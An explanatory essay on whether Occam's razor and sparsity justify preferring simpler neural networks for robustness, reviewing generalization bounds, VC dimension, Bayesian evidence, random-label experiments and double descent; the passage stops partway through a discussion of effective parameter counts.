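# Whether Occam's Razor and Sparsity Justify Simpler Neural Networks for Robustness

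## The argument for simpler networks and the objection to it

Occam's razor is the principle that, of two explanations that cover the same facts, one should prefer the simpler. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan, though Aristotle had already favored demonstrations from fewer premises. The best-known wording, that one must not multiply entities beyond necessity, comes from the Irish Franciscan John Punch in 1639. In machine learning, the principle has become engineering advice to choose the smaller or sparser of two neural networks that do a task about equally well. A sparse network leaves most of its internal connections, or most of the available inputs, unused. Engineers who follow this advice often expect the simpler network to save memory and also to be more robust, meaning that it keeps giving right answers in conditions its makers did not fully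 foresee.

### Training, overfitting and a curve with too many terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A network that labels photographs takes in the color values of the pixels and passes them through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and then applies a nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. The last layer gives a score for each possible label. Because the network is nonlinear, doubling an input or a weight need not double its effect.

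Training starts with random weights and a sample of labeled examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those labels. The training algorithm, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times.

The purpose of lowering a model's error on the sample is to lower its error on new examples. The difference between the two error rates is the *generalization gap*. Standard theory treats the sample (the *empirical distribution*) as a finite draw from an unknown distribution that also produces the new examples. *Overfitting* occurs when a model fits chance patterns in its sample so closely that it does worse on new data than a less flexible model would.

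For example, suppose the true rule is y = x and we have measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, ..., 6, but an error has raised the middle value from 3 to 4. The best-fitting straight line (by least squares) misses that point by 0.86 and runs 0.14 above the true rule everywhere. A polynomial with powers of x up to the sixth can pass through all seven points exactly, but at x = 0.5, halfway between two accurate points, it gives 1.40 instead of 0.5.

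All the polynomials with seven terms form a *model class*, the set of functions that a learning method could return. For a network, the model class contains one function for every setting of the weights. The *capacity* of a class is its flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. A common measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Interpolation* is a perfect fit to the sample, including its noise. It does not always harm prediction as it did in the example above. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example with noisy data from a cubic curve. Polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well, but a polynomial of degree 20 does not. Large neural networks also show this reversal.

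### The argument

Few people set the argument out in full. Its steps are:

1. A simpler network overfits less, because it has less freedom to follow the accidents of its sample.

2. A simpler network is easier to read. A person can see how it reaches its answers and which causes it relies on, and so can notice when it relies on the wrong ones.

3. Therefore a simpler network is more robust.

The step about overfitting is standard in teaching material. Google's machine-learning course for developers cites Occam's razor and gives the example of a model with an intricate boundary that mislabels many trees in the test data, where a straight line does better. The course recommends minimizing the sum of loss and complexity, and advises beginners to start a new project with one to three inputs. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the razor as a heuristic for preferring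 fewer parameters, all else being equal, to avoid overfitting.

The argument for simpler networks goes back to the early years of practical neural networks. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization*, cites a 1989 paper on recognizing handwritten digits, in which Yann LeCun and colleagues made it a design principle to cut free parameters as far as possible without losing too much computational power. *It's all in your head* (2026) reproduces a more cautious passage from 1992, in which David MacKay says that a complex network will nearly always fit its training examples better, but the simpler one *may* generalize better.

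*Holistic Deep Learning* (Bertsimas, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2021) includes all the parts of the argument. It says that sparsity may save memory, make a model more interpretable and reduce overfitting. It also reports that training for sparsity and stability together improves robustness, based on experiments on 45 data sets from a public repository and three image collections. The robustness result is an experimental finding, not a deduction from the other benefits, and it concerns sparsity combined with stability rather than sparsity alone.

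The argument for simpler networks is not deductively valid, because overfitting concerns new examples of the same kind as the training examples, whereas people who ask for a robust network usually want it to work under changed conditions. This gap is easy to overlook because "simple" and "robust" each have several meanings.

### What "simple" and "robust" can mean

A network can be simple because it has few parameters. It can also have many parameters, most of them zero, which is called *weight sparsity*. Engineers often produce weight sparsity by *pruning*, which means removing weights or whole units during or after training. A network has *feature sparsity* if it depends on only a few of the available inputs. Such a network can still be large. For example, a network with ten million nonzero weights may use only three columns of a table.

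Finally, a network may have *function simplicity*, meaning that the rule it computes has a short or smooth description, however many weights compute it. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained a ten-layer network with well over ten thousand weights on 64 of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. About 2 × 10^19 different rules fit those 64 examples perfectly. Yet with ordinary starting weights, the rule that training most often found was typically simpler than the true one, as measured by how well its table of outputs compresses.

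"Robust" also has several meanings. In its weakest sense it means a small generalization gap. A stronger sense is stability under *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Robustness to random corruption means still giving the right answer when the input contains noise or blur. *Adversarial robustness* means still giving the right answer when someone picks a small change to the input to cause an error. Writers switch between these senses without saying so. When Dubova and colleagues discuss robustness, they mostly mean that small changes in the training data do not lead to wildly different predictions, which is close to the absence of overfitting. Bertsimas and colleagues mean accuracy under attack, and use "stability" for a model's worst accuracy across different splits of the data into training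 and validation sets.

A network can be robust in one of these senses but not in another. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a classifier of cats and dogs whose training photographs all have a red pixel in the top-left corner. Two rules fit these data equally well. One classifies by the animal's appearance, and the other does the same but swaps the answer whenever the corner pixel is not red. Suppose training produces the second rule. The network does just as well on new photographs from the same source, so its generalization gap is small, but it mistakes cats for dogs and dogs for cats when the corner pixel is yellow. Random corruption that recolors one pixel in a hundred triggers the swap in only about one photograph in a hundred, while an attacker who knows the rule can trigger it every time by changing just the corner pixel.

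Counting parameters or nonzero weights would hardly have revealed the problem, because a network can represent the two rules almost equally easily. Counting inputs distinguishes the rules more clearly, but only if the inputs are described at the right level. The good rule uses one input and the bad rule uses two if the inputs are "looks like a cat" and "color of the corner", but if the inputs are raw pixels, the difference is one pixel among thousands.

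### The objection

Critics reply that the razor is a rule of thumb with no foundation for nonlinear models fitted to a finite sample. Sterkenburg (2023) notes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: The core argument* that Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning, called the razor "misleading" and suggested discarding it. The objection contains three separate claims, and some may apply to a given network while others do not.

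No theorem favors the simpler of two individual models, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues in detail. The classical guarantees are stronger for small model classes, but they depend on how many ways the class as a whole can fit data, not on how simple its members are. If someone picks ten polynomials of degree 50 before seeing any data, the class is very small even though its functions are very complicated, and the guarantee is as strong as it would be for ten straight lines. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, when he called the role of simplicity in such proofs "only incidental".

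It is also hard to say what makes one function simpler than another, because the length of a description depends on the language. Sterkenburg notes that for any function with a short description in one language, one can design another language in which its description is long. For example, in a language whose basic terms are "swapped answer" and "corner color", the swapping rule for cats and dogs is a single word and the sensible rule is the compound one.

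The closest thing to a counterexample is a family of bounds that apply to a single trained network and become tighter the more it can be compressed. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these bounds depend on a prior, a weighting of the possible models fixed in advance, and are tight only if models that fit the data happen to be compressible under that prior. This seems right, but it also softens the claim, because a preference for the simpler of two models can have mathematical support if one assumes something about the task.

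**The known guarantees assume that new data come from the same source as the training data.** In the classical theorems, a single distribution generates both. Aaronson and colleagues compare this to a student whose test contains only the types of problems covered in class. The theorems therefore give no guarantee once the corner pixel turns yellow, however small the model class. Sterkenburg, who defends a version of the razor for model classes, accepts this limit and notes that distribution shift threatens the definition of the error that the guarantee bounds. This claim weakens the argument's conclusion most, because three of the four meanings of "robust" involve inputs that differ from the training data. Extending the argument to those three meanings requires a further premise about what changes and what stays the same.

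In nonlinear models, the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. The standard example is the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter, α. Suppose a point is labeled "plus" where the curve is positive and "minus" where it is negative. For the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, setting α to 101π gives plus, minus, plus, and setting it to 11π gives minus, plus, plus. Some value of α produces each of the eight possible labelings, and the same holds for any number of points if the sequence is continued. The family therefore has infinite VC dimension, even though it has fewer parameters than a straight line, which has two and is far less flexible.

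The example is somewhat artificial. To label twenty points this way, α needs about twenty digits, so the parameter effectively stores the labels. A real network stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, b, so with p weights it can compute at most 2^(pb) different functions. Parameter count therefore limits capacity, but the limit may be too high to matter in practice. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data.

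These claims imply that simplicity alone does not establish robustness, though not that simple networks are fragile. They also imply that any link between simplicity and robustness must come from the task, the training method or the kind of simplicity.

### Parsimony in science, and what a simple model lets one read

The objection does little to weaken the argument's second step, about readable causes, but that step has its own difficulties, which a review by Dubova and colleagues, a group of psychologists, statisticians and philosophers, helps to show. The review defines a model as parsimonious by constraints if it can accommodate few patterns of data, and parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts. A model can be parsimonious in one sense but not the other. Quantum electrodynamics, for example, has many theoretical components, but its predictions are so precise that it can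 accommodate few patterns of data.

A model with few components is often easier to follow. Doctors, for example, have used small decision trees to prioritize victims at the site of an accident. But a nonlinear model with one parameter can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, and a person then learns very little from that parameter's value. Conversely, a large network in which only a few parameters respond to any given input may be easier to interpret than a small one in which every parameter responds to many inputs.

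A more serious problem is that a readable model can misrepresent the world. Dubova and colleagues cite a study of LEGO sets in which the estimated relation between price and the minimum age printed on the box was positive, negative or null, depending on whether the model included factors such as the number and weight of the pieces. The simplest of these models is easy to read, but anyone who interprets its one coefficient as a causal effect may be badly misled. Simplicity can therefore make it easier to see which causes a model relies on while making it harder to learn which causes operate in the world.

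They conclude more broadly that science sometimes needs complex models, citing protein structure prediction and climate forecasting, which combines dozens of models with different structures. Simplification helps when the assumption behind it is sound. It is sensible to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect, but not that aspirin has no side effects, since its effects on the body are known. Because the article reviews chosen cases, it cannot show how often complex models do better. It also describes a way to use both kinds of model, in which researchers first fit a complex model, to impose few assumptions on the data, and then compress it into a simpler one. In several of the studies it cites, the compressed model was as accurate as the original, while a simple model trained directly on the data captured less of the useful structure.

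## A guarantee for small model classes

A theorem supports the claim that a simpler network overfits less, provided that "simpler" describes the model class. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved that any program that can quickly find a nearly minimal rule consistent with its observations also learns, meaning that its rules will probably predict new observations well. Their proof uses a short calculation about finite classes, which is still the strongest mathematical argument for the razor.

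### The bound for a finite class

Let H be a class containing a finite number of rules, |H|, that is fixed before anyone sees the data. A learning method receives m labeled examples, drawn independently from one source, and returns a *consistent* rule from H, meaning one that gets all m examples right. The aim is to make it unlikely that this rule's true error rate (its error rate on new examples from the same source) exceeds some tolerance ε.

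1. Call a rule bad if its true error rate exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε.

2. The examples are independent, so a given bad rule gets all m of them right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).

3. The class contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any bad rule is consistent is at most |H|e^(−εm).

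4. This chance is no more than δ if m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

With that many examples, the probability that every consistent rule in H has an error rate of at most ε is at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds for any consistent rule the method picks and any source of data, as long as new examples come from the same source.

Suppose that ε is 0.05, δ is 0.01, and H contains every rule that 100 bits can describe. There are about 10^30 such rules, but about 1,480 examples are enough because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. Each extra bit doubles the size of the class but raises the number of examples needed by only about 14. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it by about 92.

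The class of networks with one million 16-bit weights may contain as many as 2^16,000,000 functions, in which case the formula requires about 222 million examples. CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, has 60,000 images, which is enough for rules of about 4,300 bits, or 270 weights. For the million-weight network, solving the formula for ε gives an upper bound of 185 on the error rate. This bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 1, although trained networks of this size often predict well.

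Weight sparsity reduces the number of examples the bound requires. If an engineer decides in advance to consider only networks in which 10,000 of the million weights are nonzero, specifying which weights those are takes about 81,000 bits and giving their values takes 160,000. The requirement falls from 222 million examples to 3.3 million, which is still far more than CIFAR-10 has. The bound also applies only if one of these sparse networks fits the training data.

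The class has to be chosen in advance because step 2 gives the probability that a rule fits by luck when nobody chose it for its fit. If someone picks a rule because it fits the data, the probability that it fits is 1. Otherwise, someone could look at the data, pick a rule that fits, declare that rule to be the whole class, and conclude from |H| = 1 that 92 examples are enough, even if the rule is a table of memorized answers.

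Blumer and colleagues also wanted a method that runs in reasonable time. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest one consistent with the data is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently on every large problem. They therefore relaxed the demand, as Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, explain. If the true rule takes ℓ bits to describe, an *Occam algorithm* may return a consistent rule of up to ℓ^c m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but less than 1. The rule may get longer as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sample does. The condition on m becomes, roughly,

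m ≥ (1/ε)(ℓ^c m^α ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

Because α is less than 1, the left side eventually overtakes the right. With ℓ^c = 100 and α = 1/2, it does so at about 1.9 million examples. A rule that stores every label needs about m bits, which corresponds to α = 1. The right side is then always about 14 times the left when ε is 0.05, so the guarantee covers methods that compress their data but not methods that memorize it.

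### Capacity

The formula doesn't work for a class with infinitely many members, such as all straight lines that divide a plane into two labeled regions. But many of those lines label a given sample in the same way. For 100 points with no three on the same line, straight lines can produce only 9,902 of the roughly 10^30 possible labelings. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that the number of labelings can replace the number of rules. The VC dimension summarizes this count as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3. Lines can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot produce every labeling of any set of four points. For example, no line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

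In 1989 Blumer's group proved a version of their bound for such classes. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis state it, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent rule has an error rate of at most ε once m reaches the larger of (4/ε) log(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log(13/ε), where d is the VC dimension. With base-2 logarithms and the same ε and δ as before, the bound requires about 3,850 examples for straight lines.

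With noisy data there may be no rule in the class that fits perfectly. The theory then limits the generalization gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and true error of every rule in the class differ by at most

c √((d + ln(1/δ))/m),

where c is a constant. Because of the square root, halving this limit takes about four times as many examples. Sterkenburg calls it a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee, because a person can then read the true error, approximately, off the training error. There is also a converse. By what textbooks call the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, a class has a guarantee of this kind for every possible source of data if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Covering every possible source makes the bounds pessimistic, and experiments as early as 1992 found that much smaller samples can be enough in practice.

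The one-parameter family sin(αx) has infinite VC dimension, so it has no such guarantee at any sample size. But if α is limited to 16 bits, the family contains 65,536 curves and the finite bound requires only 314 examples. Straight lines with two 16-bit parameters require 536, so rounding reverses the ranking of the two families.

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos took the sine family as evidence that capacity does not measure simplicity. Sterkenburg replies that a family able to fit anything is complex in a legitimate sense. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, who introduced philosophers to this theory, prefer to call VC dimension an alternative to simplicity. The choice of word matters little, as long as nobody applies the theorem to parameter counts without checking that they correlate with VC dimension.

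### Trading fit against complexity

A small class keeps training error close to true error, but even its best rule may be poor. The true error of the chosen rule is the true error of the best rule in the class plus any excess over it. Shrinking the class lowers the bound on this excess but tends to raise the error of the best rule. A class with a single rule has VC dimension 0 and cannot overfit, because training has no other rule to choose.

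Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method of *structural risk minimization* deals with both parts together. Before seeing the data, the user lists a sequence of classes, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the nth class a weight w(n), with weights that add up to at most 1. The method returns the rule with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty for its class. As Sterkenburg gives it, the penalty is, up to a constant factor,

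√((d(n) + ln(1/w(n)) + ln(1/δ))/m),

where d(n) is the VC dimension of the nth class.

For example, suppose there are a hundred classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. If δ is 0.05, m is 10,000 and the constant factor is 1, the penalty is 0.057 for the 25th class and 0.104 for the hundredth. If the best-fitting rule in the 25th class gets 8% of the training examples wrong and the best in the hundredth gets 4% wrong, adding the penalties gives totals of 0.137 and 0.144. The method selects the rule from the 25th class, although it makes twice as many mistakes. The penalties shrink as the number of examples grows, so with 40,000 examples and the same training errors, the totals are 0.109 and 0.092, and the method selects the more complex rule.

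Engineers seldom compute such penalties for a neural network, whose capacity is hard to determine, but they often add a simpler penalty to the training loss, which is called *regularization*. Google's advice that beginners minimize the sum of loss and complexity has the same form.

### Whether the argument assumes a simple world

Sterkenburg argues that these theorems justify a preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. His "core argument" reasons from ends to means. A person with a classification problem knows something about it, but not enough to name the right rule, and wants a method that will reliably find a rule close to the best one compatible with that knowledge. By the fundamental theorem, such a method exists only if the person can express the knowledge as a class with finite VC dimension, and the guarantee improves as the dimension falls. The person therefore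 has a reason to choose the simplest class that the knowledge allows. If that class contains no good rule, the training error will probably be high, and the person can start again with another class.

The argument's weak point is the condition "that the knowledge allows". Someone who knows little about what makes a photograph look like a cat has no good reason to commit to a small class of rules, and people mostly use deep learning for problems like this. Sterkenburg acknowledges the difficulty and extends the argument to structural risk minimization, which needs only a ranked list of classes.

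In the extended argument, how much the penalty helps depends on luck. In the example with a hundred classes, a learner who searches the largest class without a penalty has an error term of 0.101 in its guarantee. With the penalty, the term falls to 0.057 if the best rule lies in the 25th class and rises to 0.104 if it lies only in the hundredth. A lucky learner therefore gains much more than an unlucky one loses. But if 0.101 was already too large to be useful, the unlucky learner still has no useful guarantee. Sterkenburg answers that this learner will probably notice, because the chosen rule will either have a high training error or come from late in the list.

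The philosopher John Norton disagrees, arguing, as Sterkenburg reports, that talk of simplicity in science stands in for particular facts about the subject. Fitting curves in order of increasing degree works if the errors behave as the method assumes, the chosen variables make the true relations short to write down, and the curves early in the order correspond to stronger or more probable processes. If those facts do not hold, there is no reason to prefer the simpler curve.

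Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, formalize this doubt. They consider two families of models, one simple and one complex, neither of which contains the other, and assume that the data come from a model in one family, with some noise added. They then work out how many examples are enough for the learner to select a model from the right family with a given probability. A complexity penalty reduces that number if the data come from the simple family but increases it if they come from the complex one. In the second case, a learner with few examples tends to choose a simple model wrongly. With enough examples, the learner chooses correctly in both cases, with or without the penalty.

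These results are less damaging to the razor than they look. They are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, and a higher upper bound does not prove that learning is slower, as Sterkenburg notes. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues also assume in their main analysis that the learner knows the gap between the two families' lowest errors, though not which family has the lower one. They define success as finding the right family, whereas an engineer usually wants accurate predictions. With few examples, a model from the wrong but simple family can predict better than a badly estimated model from the right one.

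Still, as Norton and Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues rightly argue, and Sterkenburg accepts, the theorems hold for any list of classes fixed in advance, sensible or not, and do not show that the early classes contain a good rule. They support having a list and penalizing capacity, but preferring a straight line to a parabola whenever the two fit equally well requires some knowledge of the problem.

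### Small classes of complicated functions

Step 3 of the calculation depends only on the number of rules in the class. For example, before seeing any data, we could toss a coin for each of a million possible inputs and reverse the answers of all the 100-bit rules on the inputs where it lands heads. Each rule in the new class would almost certainly take about a million bits to describe, but the class would be no larger than before, so 1,480 examples would still be enough.

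Pearl made this point nine years before Blumer's paper. Herrmann's *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) uses it against Blumer and colleagues by proving a parallel theorem for an "anti-Occam" algorithm, which considers only the most complex rules in a class and needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm does. Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) also rejects the idea that such bounds explain or prove the razor.

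Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Herrmann's algorithm is not well defined in general, because if descriptions can be of any length, there may be no most complex rules for it to consider. They add that the calculation limits the risk that a bad rule fits by luck, but is useful only if some rule in the class fits. A learner who starts with short descriptions and gradually raises the length limit will eventually reach the true rule, as long as that rule has a description. An arbitrary small class gives no such assurance, since in the coin-tossing class, for example, a rule fits a large sample only if the true labels happen to follow the same coin tosses, which is unlikely.

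This reply defends Occam algorithms as a practical tool. It does not show that simpler rules are more likely to be true, a point on which Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann. Keinath-Esmail and Louis say that any discrete scale with a lowest value could in principle replace description length. Length is convenient because it has an obvious minimum and few descriptions are short.

Herrmann also complained that Blumer and colleagues showed only that a class with an Occam algorithm is learnable, when it would be more striking if every learnable class had an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved a partial result of this kind in 1990, for classes closed under exception lists. Roughly, this means that changing a rule's answers on a finite list of inputs gives another rule in the class. A good learner makes few mistakes on its sample, so a short list of corrections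 turns its rule into a consistent one that is still fairly short. In Board and Pitt's version, the permitted length depended on δ, but *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) showed that the result also holds without that dependence. So if one of these classes can be learned efficiently, an Occam algorithm can learn it too, though not necessarily better than other methods.

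### Equal training error and equal generalization error

Domingos argued in 1999 that people use the name "Occam's razor" for two different preferences. Some prefer the simpler of two models with the same *generalization error* (error on new data), because simplicity is desirable in itself. Others prefer the simpler of two models with the same *training error*, because they expect it to have lower generalization error.

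When two networks have equal generalization error, it is reasonable to prefer the smaller one, which takes less compute to run and may be easier to interpret. But this preference applies only once we know how well both predict, so it gives no reason to expect the simpler one to predict better. The argument for simpler networks requires that, of two models with equal training error, the simpler one is likely to generalize better, which Domingos rejected as a general rule.

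His reason was the "no free lunch" theorems. Suppose two rules agree on the training data and give opposite answers on ten other inputs. Every labeling of those inputs that favors the simpler rule has a reverse that favors the more complex rule by the same margin, so each rule gets five right on average over all 1,024 labelings. Sterkenburg accepts the point for individual rules and cites experiments from the 1990s that support it. Domingos made a related complaint about bounds like Blumer's. If someone picks a small set of rules in advance and "by good fortune" one of them fits the data closely, that rule will probably do well on new data, but the theory doesn't show how to pick the set.

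The no-free-lunch argument rules out a preference that works on every possible problem. Simpler rules may still do better on the problems people actually have, which are far from a random selection of all possible labelings. Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the success of deep learning depends on this. Neural networks learn simple functions of binary digits well but do badly on complex ones, which are the great majority, so their average performance over all such functions is no better than chance. Keinath-Esmail and Louis therefore see the main question as why the data people care about are so simple.

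### The Bayesian razor

Bayesian statistics offers a different argument, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in the early 1990s. In this approach, a model includes a *prior*, a probability distribution over its parameter settings that the user chooses before seeing the data. The *evidence* for the model is the probability of the observed data, averaged over the prior:

P(data | model) = ∫ P(data | w, model) P(w | model) dw,

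where w stands for the parameters. If two models were equally credible beforehand, the ratio of their evidence gives the odds between them afterwards.

Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. In one model, the coin is fair and there are no adjustable parameters. The other model has one parameter, the coin's probability of heads, and a prior that treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The fair-coin model gives six heads a probability of 20.5%. The adjustable model gives it a higher probability, 25.1%, if the parameter is 0.6. But the adjustable model's evidence is an average over all the settings, most of which fit worse, and that average is only 9.1%. The evidence therefore favors the fair coin by more than two to one. If the coin had landed heads nine times, the probabilities would have been 1.0% for the fair coin and 9.1% for the adjustable model, and the evidence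 would have favored the adjustable model by about nine to one.

The penalty for complexity here comes from how each model spreads its probability, so no separate penalty is needed. The adjustable model spreads its probability evenly over all eleven possible numbers of heads, so each gets little. The fair-coin model puts most of its probability on four, five or six heads, so it gives each of those results a higher probability than the adjustable model does.

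The result depends on the prior as well as the number of parameters. If the adjustable model's prior allowed only values between 0.55 and 0.65, its evidence for six heads would be about 24.7%, higher than the fair coin's, even though it would still have one more parameter.

This is why adding weights to a network need not lower the evidence for it. A weight that doesn't change the outputs on the observed inputs doesn't change the average. Even if every weight affects the outputs, a prior with a smaller variance can keep the evidence from falling. For example, a network's output might be the sum of 10,000 weights, each multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the input. If the prior gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the output has variance 10,000 and is typically around 100 in size. If the observed value is 0.5, the evidence (here a probability density) is about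 0.004, compared with 0.35 for a network with only one such weight. But if the prior gives each of the 10,000 weights a variance of 1/10,000, the output has variance 1 and the evidence is also 0.35.

Some Bayesian accounts of deep learning build on this. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe one by Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov, who say that a good model should spread probability over a very wide range of functions, but not evenly. A large network can then represent complicated functions if the data require them, while its prior still favors simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that such an account does not explain why favoring simple functions is a good idea.

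## Large networks that fit their training data perfectly

The guarantees for small model classes are of little use for modern neural networks, many of which fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. These networks raise the questions of whether having fewer parameters still reduces overfitting and whether a different kind of simplicity explains why they work.

### Random labels

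In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one chosen at random from the ten categories. They trained standard image networks on these randomly labeled images without changing any settings. A random label has no connection to its image, so no network can be expected to beat the 10% accuracy of guessing on new images. The networks still learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels.

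The table gives results with all explicit regularization switched off. With the true labels, every network reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
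| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The Inception network's generalization gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, although the architecture, number of weights and training method were the same. The classical bound on the gap holds for every source of data, including one that labels images at random. For this model class and number of examples, the bound therefore can't be much below 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels too. Any other bound that ignores the labels has the same problem.

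Training reached functions that fit arbitrary labels, so the part of the model class it can reach does not have low capacity. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned the remaining pattern while memorizing the random labels.

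Explicit penalties on complexity made little difference on CIFAR-10. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, switching off all regularization lowered a larger Inception network's accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%. But data augmentation alone, which trains the network on cropped and recolored copies of the images, recovered 13 of those points. Augmentation builds in the fact that such changes don't alter a photograph's label, which is not a preference for simple functions.

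A network does not need to be very large to fit arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights combine each input into a single number, which places the inputs at different points along a line. Each of the n hidden units switches on just before one of these points and stays on for all later ones. The first unit's output weight sets the output for the first point, the second unit's sets the output for the second point without changing the first, and so on. The experiment used 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images of 2,352 numbers each after cropping, so 102,352 weights would be enough, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

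Reducing the number of weights therefore does little to prevent memorizing unless the reduction is drastic. The number of weights also does not predict how well these four networks generalize. The network with the fewest weights had the largest generalization gap on the true labels.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that adding parameters can even reduce the error on new data. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each model computed N random features of an image, and training adjusted only the weights on those features. As N grew, test error fell and then rose, as classical theory predicts. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model was useless as a classifier. This is the *interpolation threshold*, the point at which a model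 has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Beyond the threshold, the error fell again and ended up below its lowest value before the peak.

They called this pattern *double descent*. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits, gave a similar curve. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units, because the network had to match ten outputs for each image.

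A small example shows how an extra parameter can help. Suppose a model predicts a number by adding up weighted features, and there are two training examples. The first has feature values 1 and 1 and a target of 0. The second has feature values 1 and 1.01 and a target of 1. Only the weights −100 and 100 fit both examples. With those weights, the model predicts 5 for a new example with values 1 and 1.05, and 5 is far outside the range of the targets. If we add a third feature, with value 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit. The set with the smallest sum of squares puts a weight of almost exactly 1 on the new feature and almost nothing on the others. If the new example has a value of 0.5 for the third feature, the model then predicts about 0.5.

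When several sets of weights fit the data, Belkin and colleagues' random-feature models use the smallest. At the threshold only one set fits, so the model uses it even if its weights are large. With more features, more sets fit, and the smallest of them gets smaller. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, a scaled measure of weight size fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

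The peak is easy to avoid in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that suitable regularization, including stopping training early, removes it, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Belkin and colleagues estimated that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate ImageNet, more than many networks for that dataset had, so the classical curve could still apply there. Even without a peak, the advice to prefer fewer parameters requires error to rise with size, and in the scaling studies larger models generally did better.

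### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) reply in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the classical curve returns if one measures complexity properly. They reanalyzed Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that in each one the method of adding parameters changes partway along the horizontal axis.

The change is easiest to see with trees. A decision tree sorts examples into "leaves" and predicts the average label in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more leaves. Once extra leaves were no longer useful, they added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees. More leaves let the model follow individual examples more closely, while averaging trees smooths out the peculiarities of each tree. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately,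 and neither produced a double descent. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees at a different point.

In linear regression, the switch is hidden and happens once there are more features than training examples. With n examples, the solution with the smallest weights is then equivalent to fitting n coefficients, one for each of n combined features that the method constructs without using the labels. Adding features improves these combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

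Curth and colleagues then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. All these methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the list of weights that a model gives to the n training labels when it predicts for input x, the effective number over m new inputs is

p = (n/m) Σ ‖s(xⱼ)‖²,

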